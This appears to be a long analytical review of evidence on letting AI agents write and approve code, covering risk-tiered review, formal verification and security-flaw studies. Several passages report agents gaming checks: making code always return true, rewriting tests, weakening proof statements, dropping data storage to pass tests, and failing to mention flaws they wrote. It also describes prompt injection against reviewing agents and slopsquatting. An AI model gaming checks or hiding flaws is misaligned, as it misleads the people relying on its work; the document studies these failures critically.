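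From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. This is encouraging, because an overloaded process would normally get worse as volume rises. But if merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40 percent, the team would have reverted about 20 percent more changes. The share can also fall because agents split the same work into smaller pieces. If one bad change becomes two and only one of them is bad, the revert share halves, although the amount of bad code may be the same. The team was also improving its tests and AI reviewers, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the tiers.

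Review also spreads knowledge of the code, a benefit that is lost when nobody reads the changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's statement that no one keeps a complete picture of the codebase. Adams and colleagues think Meta's trade-off between speed and shared knowledge is favorable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from the ones people usually review, but they expect this could shift as automation expands. If it does, reviews of high-risk changes will get worse because reviewers will know less about the surrounding code.

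Anthropic now sells a version of risk-based approval. A company writes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the code and where Claude may approve them. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, changes to billing code need approval from two people, and changes to sample data for tests need approval from one person once the AI review passes. *Claude Ship* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the product launched on November 23, after GitHub gave its Copilot assistant a similar power to approve changes in September. The approval feature is still in beta, according to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026).

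A company can first run the policy in observe mode, which shows the policy's decisions without enforcing them. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* recommends switching to enforcement when those decisions match those of the company's reviewers. This is a sensible precaution if the reviewers were reading carefully, but a match is easy to achieve and doesn't prove much if they were approving half of all changes without comment.

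### What 671 changes can rule out

Vercel's trial is the most informative of the three because it reports counts, but the counts are small. Engineers reverted none of the 671 unreviewed changes. Vercel used the Wilson interval, a standard method, to estimate how high the true revert rate could still plausibly be. With no reverts in n changes, the upper end of the 95 percent interval is z² / (n + z²), where z is 1.96. For 671 changes, that is about 0.57 percent, or 1 in 175.

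Vercel notes that this is below its own safety limit of 1 percent, but it is also well above 0.39 percent, the revert rate of the low-risk changes that people reviewed. The trial could have produced the same result even if skipping review had raised the true revert rate by almost half.

The 0.39 percent figure is uncertain because it depends on only two reverts. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.4 percent. Newcombe's method, a common way of combining the two groups' intervals, shows that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be anywhere from 1.4 percentage points lower than the rate for reviewed changes to 0.25 points higher. At around 230 unreviewed merges a week, a rate 0.25 points higher would mean about 30 more reverts a year.

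Whether that matters depends on what the 30 are, since the time saved would justify 30 misaligned buttons but not one leaked customer database. Vercel's statement that skipping review made no measurable difference is true, but a trial of this size could have detected only a large difference. Vercel would have needed about 6,000 changes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the 0.39 percent rate.

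A revert is also a narrow measure of harm. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that engineers fix some faults without a revert or a formal incident, and revert some changes only as a precaution. If the invoice page let customers read each other's invoices, the change would count as a success until somebody noticed the problem.

Vercel reports that reviewers formally asked for changes on 0.9 percent of low-risk pull requests. At that rate, they would have sent back about six of the 671 that nobody reviewed. Engineers reverted none of the 671, so either those problems were too small to matter or nobody has found them yet.

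### Why the low-risk group looks so safe

Vercel's comparison was not randomized, and its "control group" appears to consist of changes that somebody chose to have reviewed. Engineers could request a review of any low-risk change, and Vercel says that 43 percent of low-risk changes got a voluntary review. The 513 reviewed changes are also 43 percent of the 1,184 in the comparison.

Engineers are more likely to ask for a second opinion on a change they feel uneasy about, so the reviewed group may have been riskier to begin with. In that case, its two reverts are weak evidence of what review achieves. The bias may be small, since Vercel says some teams like reviewing each other's work, and 70 percent of the voluntary reviews produced no comments. Vercel could have avoided the problem by requiring review for a random half of the low-risk changes.

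A bigger problem is that Meta compares changes RADAR handled with all other changes. The eligibility rules and risk score are meant to pick changes that are unlikely to cause incidents. If they work at all, those changes will do better than the rest no matter who reviews them, or if nobody does.

The published accuracy of the Diff Risk Score gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. The 10 percent of changes that the score rates riskiest include 60 percent of those that go on to cause incidents. Suppose Meta approved the safer half of all changes without any review. Even if the score ranked the other 90 percent no better than chance, the safer half would contain only about 22 percent of the incident-causing changes, compared with 78 percent in the riskier half, so its incident rate would be less than a third as high.

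That is still a long way from a fiftieth. But Meta also excludes sensitive code, admits only runbooks with no recent incidents, and favors edits such as formatting that are very unlikely to cause an incident. Each of these lowers the incident rate before the AI reviewer sees the code. The reviewer may well lower it further, but we can't tell from the ratio by how much. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the changes were not randomly assigned and that other differences could influence the results.

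The denominator for both rates is all 535,290 changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge. Some of those presumably went on to a human reviewer, so the rates aren't limited to code that no person had checked.

Experts at Meta examined every incident and, if a loosely worded footnote means what it seems to, concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This finding is more reassuring about RADAR than about human reviewers. For judging whether human review would have prevented the incidents, it is better evidence than the ratios, although the experts knew what had gone wrong and worked for the company that built the system.

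### What ends up in the low tier

Vercel's classifier labels 93 percent of data-integrity changes and 92 percent of security changes HIGH. It labels the rest LOW, and these can merge without a reviewer unless one of the hard rules applies. If, for example, 20 of the 400 weekly pull requests affected security, the classifier would label about 80 security changes LOW over a year. Most would probably be harmless, since most security changes are correct, but a mistake in one of them could do far more damage than many cosmetic mistakes combined.

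A change to the login page is easy to recognize as a security matter, so the misses are probably concentrated among changes that look like something else. With the invoice button, the agent left out the line that checks whether the invoice belongs to the customer requesting it. Vercel's model has to quote its evidence from the diff, so it can't cite the missing line. It might still choose HIGH because the page displays customer data, or it might choose LOW because the change adds a button.

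Size alone doesn't determine how risky a change is. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a live service. Anthropic's AI reviewer found problems in 84 percent of changes of more than 1,000 lines, but also in 31 percent of those under 50 lines.

Some of the categories are questionable too. Vercel's low tier includes features behind a switched-off flag, which makes sense when the code is merged. But turning the flag on later may involve no new code and so no new pull request. Unless the company has a separate check at that point, the invoice button could reach every customer without anyone having reviewed it. Vercel's low tier also includes tests, although a weakened test can let a bad payment change through later. Meta is more careful about tests and keeps runbooks with "test" in their names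 out of automatic merging. New outside packages, such as the one that makes the shop's PDFs, appear on neither of Vercel's lists.

Classifiers also make the opposite mistake and flag safe changes as risky. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that makes software for connecting business systems, built an AI check to flag changes with wide effects. Cazalet, in *How MuleSoft Is Raising the Trust Bar for AI-Generated Code*, reports that only 45 percent of its warnings were correct in a test on 75 pull requests, because it often treated routine maintenance as a danger to the whole system. MuleSoft requires 95 percent before a check may block merges, so it never showed this one to developers. A tiering system with that many false alarms would be safe but would save reviewers little work, since they would end up reading nearly everything.

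An author's description of a change can also mislead a classifier that reads it, as Anthropic's documentation admits and Mawer (2026) points out in *Claude Approvals*. Mawer proposes that classifiers be allowed to add reviewers but never remove them, because wrongly adding a reviewer takes a few minutes of somebody's time, while wrongly removing one may let a dangerous change reach users. Only plain facts, such as which files changed, could then reduce the number of approvers.

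Basing approval on plain facts about a change can also fail if the company picks the wrong facts. Mawer tried the more permissive of Anthropic's suggested starter policies on a real repository. Almost every change to the agents' instructions, the outside packages or the configuration of the automated checks could have merged without anyone but its author looking at it. The Claude Code team requires a person to review changes to the configuration of the automated checks in its own repository.

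Mawer's rule would forbid the central feature of Vercel's system, which lets changes skip the reviewer when a model labels them LOW. The shop could still let changes to its help pages merge without a reviewer, because a list of folders can identify them. But it would lose much of the time saved on ordinary code, where harmless and dangerous edits can be in the same file.

A company that wants to keep the classifier could send a random one in twenty of its LOW changes to a careful reviewer who doesn't know the label. At Vercel's volume, this would take about a dozen reviews a week. After a year, the company would have about 600 reviews and a fair estimate of how often a person would have stopped a LOW change.

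## The case for machine checks in place of human approval

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that coding agents are now good enough to take over most code review, and that companies gain little by having people read what agents write. Monperrus also rejects the assumption behind reviewing a random one in twenty low-risk changes, which is that a careful person is the right standard for judging the machine.

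### What Monperrus proposes

Code review is supposed to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of what is changing. Monperrus argues that agents can do all of this at lower cost. A human reviewer reads the changed lines and leaves a comment, while an agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history, then fix any problems it finds and rerun the tests. Developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and they often wait more than a day for a response to their own changes.

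At many companies, an agent writes the code and a person reviews it. Monperrus calls this compromise a dead end. Agents produce hundreds of lines that look right and pass the tests, so reviewers approve them without finding the subtle errors. Agents also speed up authors but not reviewers, so the queue grows and people read even less carefully. Fowler (2026) reports in *Fragments* that participants at an industry retreat came to a similar view, that the bottleneck is now verifying code rather than generating it.

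Monperrus would still ask people to approve high-risk changes, novel architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. A person would also step in when the reviewing agent's confidence is low. These exceptions make the proposal closer to risk tiers than its title suggests. The main difference is that it treats more changes as routine than Vercel's low tier does, letting agents approve ordinary features, bug fixes and updates to outside packages. The invoice button would therefore probably merge without a human approver.

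Monperrus acknowledges that the paper presents no new experiment and relies on earlier studies. Those would be enough if they had compared today's agents with human reviewers on the same changes, but they did not. The main evidence is SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, where the best systems went from fixing under 2 percent of the bugs to over 80 percent in a few years. But agents taking that test start with a description of the bug, whereas a reviewer has to notice bugs that nobody has described. The two studies cited for the quality of AI review comments date from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence for or against current agents.

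Meta's and Anthropic's figures are enough to support the claim that human review can't keep pace, but the claim that agents review at least as well as people needs an experiment. Researchers could plant known defects in real changes and give the same changes to agents and to people who have a realistic amount of time to review them.

It is also unclear whether the compromise is collapsing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined agent-written pull requests on public GitHub projects. The share merged without human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. These projects were moving towards the arrangement that Monperrus considers unstable. But in 40.1 percent of cases, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had prompted the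 agent. Agarwal and colleagues found that the trend in independent review can reverse depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

The argument seems weakest on shared knowledge. Monperrus says, correctly, that agents can write explanations and updated documentation for each merge, but somebody has to read them. A passage that Willison (2026) quotes better describes how teams used to learn. A programmer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code had to read it and ask questions first. Monperrus concedes that teams would lose some of these conversations and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead. He also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request to manipulate the reviewing agent, and that nobody has a complete defense against this.

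### Programmers who stopped reading

On July 23, 2026, Robert C. Martin said he didn't read his agents' code because doing so would keep him from benefiting from their productivity. The constraints he relied on included mutation testing, in which a tool plants small bugs in the code to see whether the tests fail. According to Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026), he compared this to trusting a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run and whose output programmers don't check.

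The comparison with compilers has two limits. A compiler works from source code that already settles nearly everything the program should do, while a ticket for an invoice button leaves most of the decisions open. Compiler bugs are also easier to manage. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that when engineers find a bug in a mechanical translation rule, they can fix every translation that uses it. Correcting one piece of a language model's output fixes only that piece.

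Martin's position has since shifted. According to *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026), he described controlling the agents on August 19 as hard, focused work, "even though I barely look at the code". A few days later he described a loop in which agents diagnose problems, fix them, audit the fixes and repair whatever the audit finds. By October, Seemann was reporting that Martin had "walked back on his harness use". The harness is the set of tests and constraints around the agents, so this doesn't necessarily mean he went back to reading code. But it weakens the July statement, because he had thought the constraints made it safe to stop reading.

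Other experienced programmers agree with at least part of what Martin said. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief*, a 2026 blog post by an engineer who started in 1981, defends him outright. Willison argues more mildly that reading every line is sometimes necessary but was never the most effective way to validate a change. His point is a good argument for adding other checks. Whether those checks can replace reading depends on what they cover, and few teams have published enough for others to judge that.

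### StrongDM's software factory

The security company StrongDM makes none of Monperrus's exceptions. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes its AI team, founded in July 2025, whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code.

The team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough, because an agent could pass a narrow test by making the code always return "true", or rewrite the test to match the code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. It runs thousands of scenarios an hour against copies of services such as Okta, Slack and Google Drive. It estimates what fraction of all runs would probably satisfy the user, and calls this "satisfaction".

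Satisfying the user in 99 percent of runs might be excellent for a program that summarizes meetings, but StrongDM's team was building software that manages permissions. One of the ten failures in 1,000 runs could give a former employee access to company files. An average doesn't show how serious each failure is, so the team also has to decide which scenarios must never fail. The copied services are another risk, because agents built those too, and the product could work perfectly with a copy of Okta that behaves differently from the real one. According to Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, the copies' creator tried to limit this risk by making them compatible with the services' widely used public client libraries.

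Willison visited the three-person team in October 2025, only three months after it started, and saw working demonstrations. The team has since released a system of about 32,000 lines for storing agents' conversation histories, so the method can produce substantial software. But McCarthy gives no defect rates or incident counts, so we can't tell whether StrongDM's code is better or worse than code that people reviewed. Vercel and Meta, which kept human reviewers for many of their changes, have published much more evidence. The method may also be expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, and Willison finds the approach far less interesting if it costs around $20,000 a month.

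If StrongDM's software lets in the wrong person, no engineer will have read or approved the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the company's approach inverts how we assign responsibility for software, and that regulation isn't ready for it. A more general objection is that machines can't bear responsibility. In response, Monperrus would keep a named person responsible for regulated code and move ethical questions to the stages where a company sets requirements and monitors the running system. This only partly answers the objection, because companies sometimes don't learn which code was dangerous until it has hurt somebody.

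A company could instead make a named owner responsible for the service, as Brandwine is for his agent's scripts. But the owner would have to understand what the checks rule out, and she couldn't learn that from a satisfaction score of 99 percent.

### Proving that code is correct

Tests and scenarios cover only the cases somebody tries. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database still passed the tests. Formal verification aims to cover every case by proving that the code meets a specification for every permitted input. The specification states in mathematical terms what the program must do, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so a company can accept one from an agent it doesn't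 trust.

The specification for a function that finds the largest number in a non-empty list L sets two conditions for the result m: m is in L, and x ≤ m for every x in L. The code sets m to the first number, then goes through the rest and replaces m whenever it finds a larger one. After one number, m is the largest so far. If m is the largest of the first k numbers, it will also be the largest of the first k + 1, because the code compares it with the next number and keeps the larger. For any non-empty list L, m is therefore the largest number in L when the code reaches the end.

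Proofs about real software are much longer, and people used to write them by hand. seL4, an operating system kernel, has about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly twenty person-years to verify. In 2026, agents took over much of this work. In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026) reported that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 318 targeted statements about one library without expert help. Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

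In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs, made with the company Theorem, about 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Many libraries already have a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds the library random data to see whether it crashes. Software turns each harness into a mathematical statement that the compiled program does not crash on any input under 64 megabytes, and Claude writes the proof. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the statement for the new version.

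The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing would be unlikely to find. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but nobody needs to read them because the checker verifies them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard.

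Writing new software together with its proof is harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents specifications for 43 repositories and 90 minutes per repository. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 percent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 repositories, and there were ten that no agent completed. Of the specifications the best agent failed to prove, 14 percent failed because the grader rejected its work for cheating. Newer models may well do better, but a company relying on such proofs would need similar protection against cheating.

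Proofs make approval easier because a person can read the specification instead of the code. One zkSecurity researcher says that 20 lines of cryptic proof after a specification are there only for the proof checker. A company that adopts formal verification may still want a human approver, who would have a much shorter document to approve.

### Whether the specification is what people wanted

If the specification for the list function doesn't require that m is in L, the function could return 15 for the list [5, 3, 7] and still meet the specification, because no number in the list is larger than 15. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an even weaker specification, which requires only that the result isn't negative, so a function that always returns 0 meets it.

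Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be, so acceptance mostly meant that they were well formed and would finish running. The researchers' own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11 to 15 percent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests, most likely because the specifications were incomplete.

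Anthropic's proofs cover only what the harnesses do. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data in pieces. Its harness reads once, and a proof correctly shows that a single read never goes wrong. But if a program has 64 bytes of data and asks for 40 bytes twice, the library checks the second request against the full 64 bytes instead of the 24 that remain, and reads 16 bytes past the end. The researchers propose harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls. Proofs for these are harder, so they have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges.

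Even a proof that covered every sequence of calls would not protect the shop's invoices, because a page that shows one customer another's invoice doesn't crash. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), logic bugs (in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work) rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

The shop could instead specify that the page returns an invoice only if it belongs to the logged-in customer. This rule is short enough for a product manager to check in plain English, and a proof would rule out the leak that a hurried reviewer might miss. The misread ticket is harder to catch, because the agent would put today's prices in the specification and then prove that the code uses them.

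Agents may also get the specification wrong even when people have stated the requirement clearly. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, cite a study in which an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean, a language for writing proofs. Lean's checker accepted 89.5 percent of the translated statements, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. An agent rewarded for finishing proofs also has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove instead of fixing the bug in the code.

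### Whether the assumptions hold in the running system

Proofs sometimes concern a model of the program instead of the program. When researchers asked Claude to model part of Etcd, a widely used database, it essentially reproduced the specification from the academic paper behind the design, according to Tolmach and Klaus. The result passed every check but bore little relation to Etcd's code. Anthropic avoided this problem by working from the compiled program. But its proofs assume a RISC-V processor and a program that does one thing at a time, so they don't automatically apply to a busy server with a different kind of chip.

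The compression program lean-zip shows both the strength and the limits of proof. Ten agents wrote it in Lean and proved that, for any data under a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude tried to break the program with 105 million test runs. Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, which is impressive for software of this kind. It did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the unverified code that opens archive files, where a 156-byte file could cause a crash. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on.

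The proof checker can be wrong too. Lean has had a bug that affected the soundness of its proofs, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-generated proofs. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof that exploited a flaw in the system. A list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one, that Lean's compiler works correctly, which could have made a careful reader suspicious.

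The invoice page would depend on more ordinary assumptions, such as that the login system identifies customers correctly and that the database lists the right owner for each invoice. If an engineer mixed up the owners while moving the data to a new server, the page could show customers each other's invoices without violating the specification.

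## How often AI-written changes carry security flaws and hidden dependencies

How much checking an AI-written change needs depends partly on how often such changes go wrong. Published figures range from under 2 percent to more than 80 percent, largely because researchers measure different things. Some give agents test tasks with a known security trap and count how often the agents fall into it. Others scan code that developers have already committed (saved to a project's history) and count the suspicious lines. Still others ask managers whether AI-written code has led to outages. The shop's leaky invoice page would fail a test designed to catch the leak, but it could pass a scan, and no manager would report an incident until a customer noticed.

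### Flaws in answers to test tasks

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. The researchers took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and asked six agents to write it again. Each vulnerability became three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

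The six agents produced working code in 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the 450 tasks, but code that also withstood the attack in far fewer. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that did both, at 25.1 percent. The other five, including GPT-5.6 Sol, ranged from 16.4 to 24.7 percent.

In one task, an agent using Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature for importing uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks, fixed a bug they revealed, and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked. But it read the uploaded files with a library's default settings, which let whoever made a file choose what kinds of objects the program creates, and it failed all four security tests.

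The three-quarters figure doesn't apply to AI-written changes in general, because every task comes from a place where somebody had already made a security mistake, and the researchers favored vulnerabilities with complicated fixes. Most changes at the shop don't carry that kind of risk. The results also can't show whether agents are worse than people. The original programmers would have scored zero because the benchmark consists of their mistakes, and nobody gave the same tasks to a fresh group of programmers. The security tests look for one known flaw per task, so code that passes them may have others.

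A company can learn more from the success rates for each kind of flaw than from the overall rate. Across all six agents, 34.3 percent of attempts at memory-safety tasks succeeded. These tasks usually need a check that careful programmers include anyway, such as whether a position lies inside a list. The rate was 18.3 percent when the code had to control who could do what, and 0.7 percent when it had to withhold information. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents write secure code as a side effect of writing good code, and do badly when security depends on a rule that nobody stated. The shop's rule that customers may see only their own invoices is one example.

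Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7 to 46.2 percent and two other agents' scores by about 16 points each, while DeepSeek V4 Pro barely improved. The agents still failed more than half of the tasks and remained very poor at withholding information. A ticket that says who may see an invoice would probably help more than a general request for security, though the experiment did not test this.

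Two security companies have paid for similar measurements. One of them, Checkmarx, funded a study of four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 200 tasks. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83 to 95 percent of the tasks correctly, up from 44 to 61 percent for an earlier generation. Only 24 to 36 percent of the answers were both correct and free of the flaw the task was designed to expose. Checkmarx says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

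Veracode has tracked more than 100 models and reports an average security pass rate of 56 percent (Constantin, 2026, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*), up from 55 percent the year before. An average over so many models is a poor guide to the few that companies use most, and GPT-5.5 reached 68 percent (Trent, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*). *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes progress as slow and reports a ranking that Claude and GPT-6 led by the end of October.

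### Agents copy the flaws around them

An agent's results also depend heavily on the code already in the project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. In each pair, the agent had to write the same missing code, and the only difference was whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check.

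Without that check nearby, the share of secure results fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 91 to 42 percent. The same model scored under 25 percent in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, so a model's vulnerability rate means little without a description of the tasks it was measured on.

The effect was much smaller when the agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones. Insecure neighboring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. This is consistent with agents copying most when the task requires them to read existing code, as it usually does at a company with an old codebase.

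When the researchers asked three of the agents to review the faulty code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 64 to 76 percent of cases. Unless asked, they rarely mentioned it. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The researchers asked only about faulty code, so it isn't clear how many false alarms the agents would raise about sound code.

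Many companies tell their agents to follow the conventions of the existing code. In this experiment, that instruction made the problem worse, widening the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warnings about copying bugs, or general security reminders, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. Sun and colleagues worry about a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes a model for the next one. They tested only one step of that cycle, but their advice to fix old vulnerabilities before giving agents new work seems sensible whether or not the cycle occurs.

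### Flaws in code that developers committed

Rates of new security flaws are far lower in ordinary work. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 public GitHub projects, all marked as involving an AI assistant. They ran static scanners, which examine code without running it, on the files before and after each commit. The scanners found new security issues in 5,142 commits, or 1.7 percent.

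That figure could be too high or too low. Many of the issues are only risky patterns. The most common, at 38 percent of the total, is a file path assembled from several parts, which is harmless unless an outsider controls one of them. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues of all kinds by hand and judged about 86 percent to be real. They also report that their method found every real issue in the sample, but the sample contained only issues that the scanners had flagged, so it could not show what the scanners had missed. A scanner would probably miss the hole in the invoice page, because the flaw is a missing line.

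*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests by agents with pull requests by people from projects that agents also worked on. At least one suspicious pattern appeared in 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of the people's. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5 percent, but its typical pull request was also more than nine times as long as a person's. The data end in July 2025, so they describe older agents, and they include unmerged pull requests.

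Studies conflict on how often AI-written changes carry security flaws. *SWE-chat* (2026) counts 0.47 new scanner findings per 1,000 committed lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in commits that people and agents wrote together and 0.12 in commits that people wrote alone. Vibe coding usually means describing what you want and accepting the agent's code without reading it closely.

Both results may be right. The agents in Kraishan's data worked on fairly popular public projects, where people probably gave them limited tasks and expected someone to review the code. The low figure for joint work also suggests that how people use an agent matters more than whether they use one. But people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of programs, so the gap doesn't necessarily come from people not reading the code.

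A lower rate of flaws per line also doesn't guarantee fewer flaws in total. If a developer produces three times as much code as before, as Meta's figures suggest, the rate has to fall by two thirds to keep the total constant.

Agents remove security flaws as well as add them. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) reports that 98.5 percent of agents' "silent" pull requests, the ones that drew no discussion, left the number of vulnerabilities in a project unchanged, but that figure would include pull requests that fixed one flaw and added another. Liu and colleagues counted additions and fixes separately and found that AI-marked commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents' security patches often contain injection flaws (which let an attacker slip commands into the data a program handles)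 and similar weaknesses, and that maintainers merge many of these patches anyway.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which counts only confirmed and published vulnerabilities, traced 78 to AI-written commits between May 2025 and late March 2026. Of these, 43 were critical or high in severity. The monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

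Vibe Security Radar starts from the fix for a vulnerability, finds the commit that introduced the faulty lines, and looks for an AI tool's signature. By its own account, it misses tools that leave no signature and can't cover closed-source code, so its count of 78 is a minimum. The rise could reflect worse code, more AI-written code or more people looking for flaws. Five of the ten latest entries concerned one program, the AI assistant OpenClaw.

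### Infrastructure code

A mistake in code that sets up servers, networks and permissions can open a private database to the internet as soon as somebody applies the change. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) matched 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same project and roughly the same time. All changed Amazon cloud configurations written for Terraform, a tool that builds infrastructure from code. Agents introduced at least one problem in 10.4 percent of their pull requests, compared with 10.3 percent for people.

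The researchers counted "sustainability smells," not security flaws. These smells are signs of waste or poor upkeep, such as oversized servers and logs that nobody ever deletes. The most common was a missing shared record of what Terraform had already built. Agents and people look alike on these measures, though with moderate uncertainty. The agents' odds of introducing a problem could plausibly be anywhere from 17 percent lower to 25 percent higher than people's.

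In the same study, when developers submitted agents' work under their own names, 14.2 percent of the pull requests broadened permissions, compared with 9.8 percent of purely human ones. The researchers don't consider that difference established. Among agent changes that added to existing infrastructure, the share was 24.1 percent. These changes aren't all flaws, because new features often need broader permissions. But the figures are a good reason to have a person review such changes, particularly because agents' infrastructure pull requests are about four times as long as people's.

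### What the outage surveys can show

Two surveys from 2026 seem to show that AI-written code is causing outages. For New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding* (2026), Hanover Research surveyed 200 technology managers at US companies that use AI to write software. *AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 78 percent said incidents increased after AI-generated code went live, and 86 percent said senior staff were spending more time fixing code.

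In the other survey, Undo polled 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop critical software on complex codebases. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81 percent had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The leaders also said that 35 percent of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it.

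Both sponsors sell products that address the needs their surveys reported. New Relic sells monitoring software, and 96 percent of its respondents rated the ability to observe running AI-written code as very or extremely important. Undo sells debugging tools, and its survey found that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. The sponsors had a reason to ask these questions and publicize the results, though that doesn't make the answers false.

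The 81 percent figure is roughly what we would expect even if AI had made no difference to code quality. Suppose AI writes half of a company's code, and that half is as reliable as the rest. If the company has three incidents in six months, each with an even chance of coming from AI-written code, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. A large company with a complicated system could easily have three incidents in that time.

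New Relic's question about an increase avoids that problem, but companies that adopt agents usually release more code, and more releases bring more incidents even if each release is as safe as before. The managers were also giving their impressions and may never have traced an incident to a particular change. At Amazon, even people who had the incident documents disagreed about whether AI was one of the causes. Neither survey had a comparison group of similar companies that don't use AI.

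A company could get better evidence by tracing each incident to the change that caused it, then comparing AI-written and human-written changes of similar size and risk. Large companies already have most of the necessary records.

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites a Wired report that nearly 380,000 vibe-coded apps were open to the public and that 5,000 of them, about 1.3 percent, were leaking sensitive medical, financial or company data. We can't tell from these figures how many would have leaked if the same people had built them without AI.

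### Packages that nobody chose

The flaws so far have been in code that the agent wrote, but the shop's invoice button also relies on code from elsewhere, including the package that makes PDFs. Programmers download such packages by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

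Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the package names it invents, and register a malicious package under one of them. If the model later recommends that package to a developer who installs it, the attacker's code can run on the developer's computer. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

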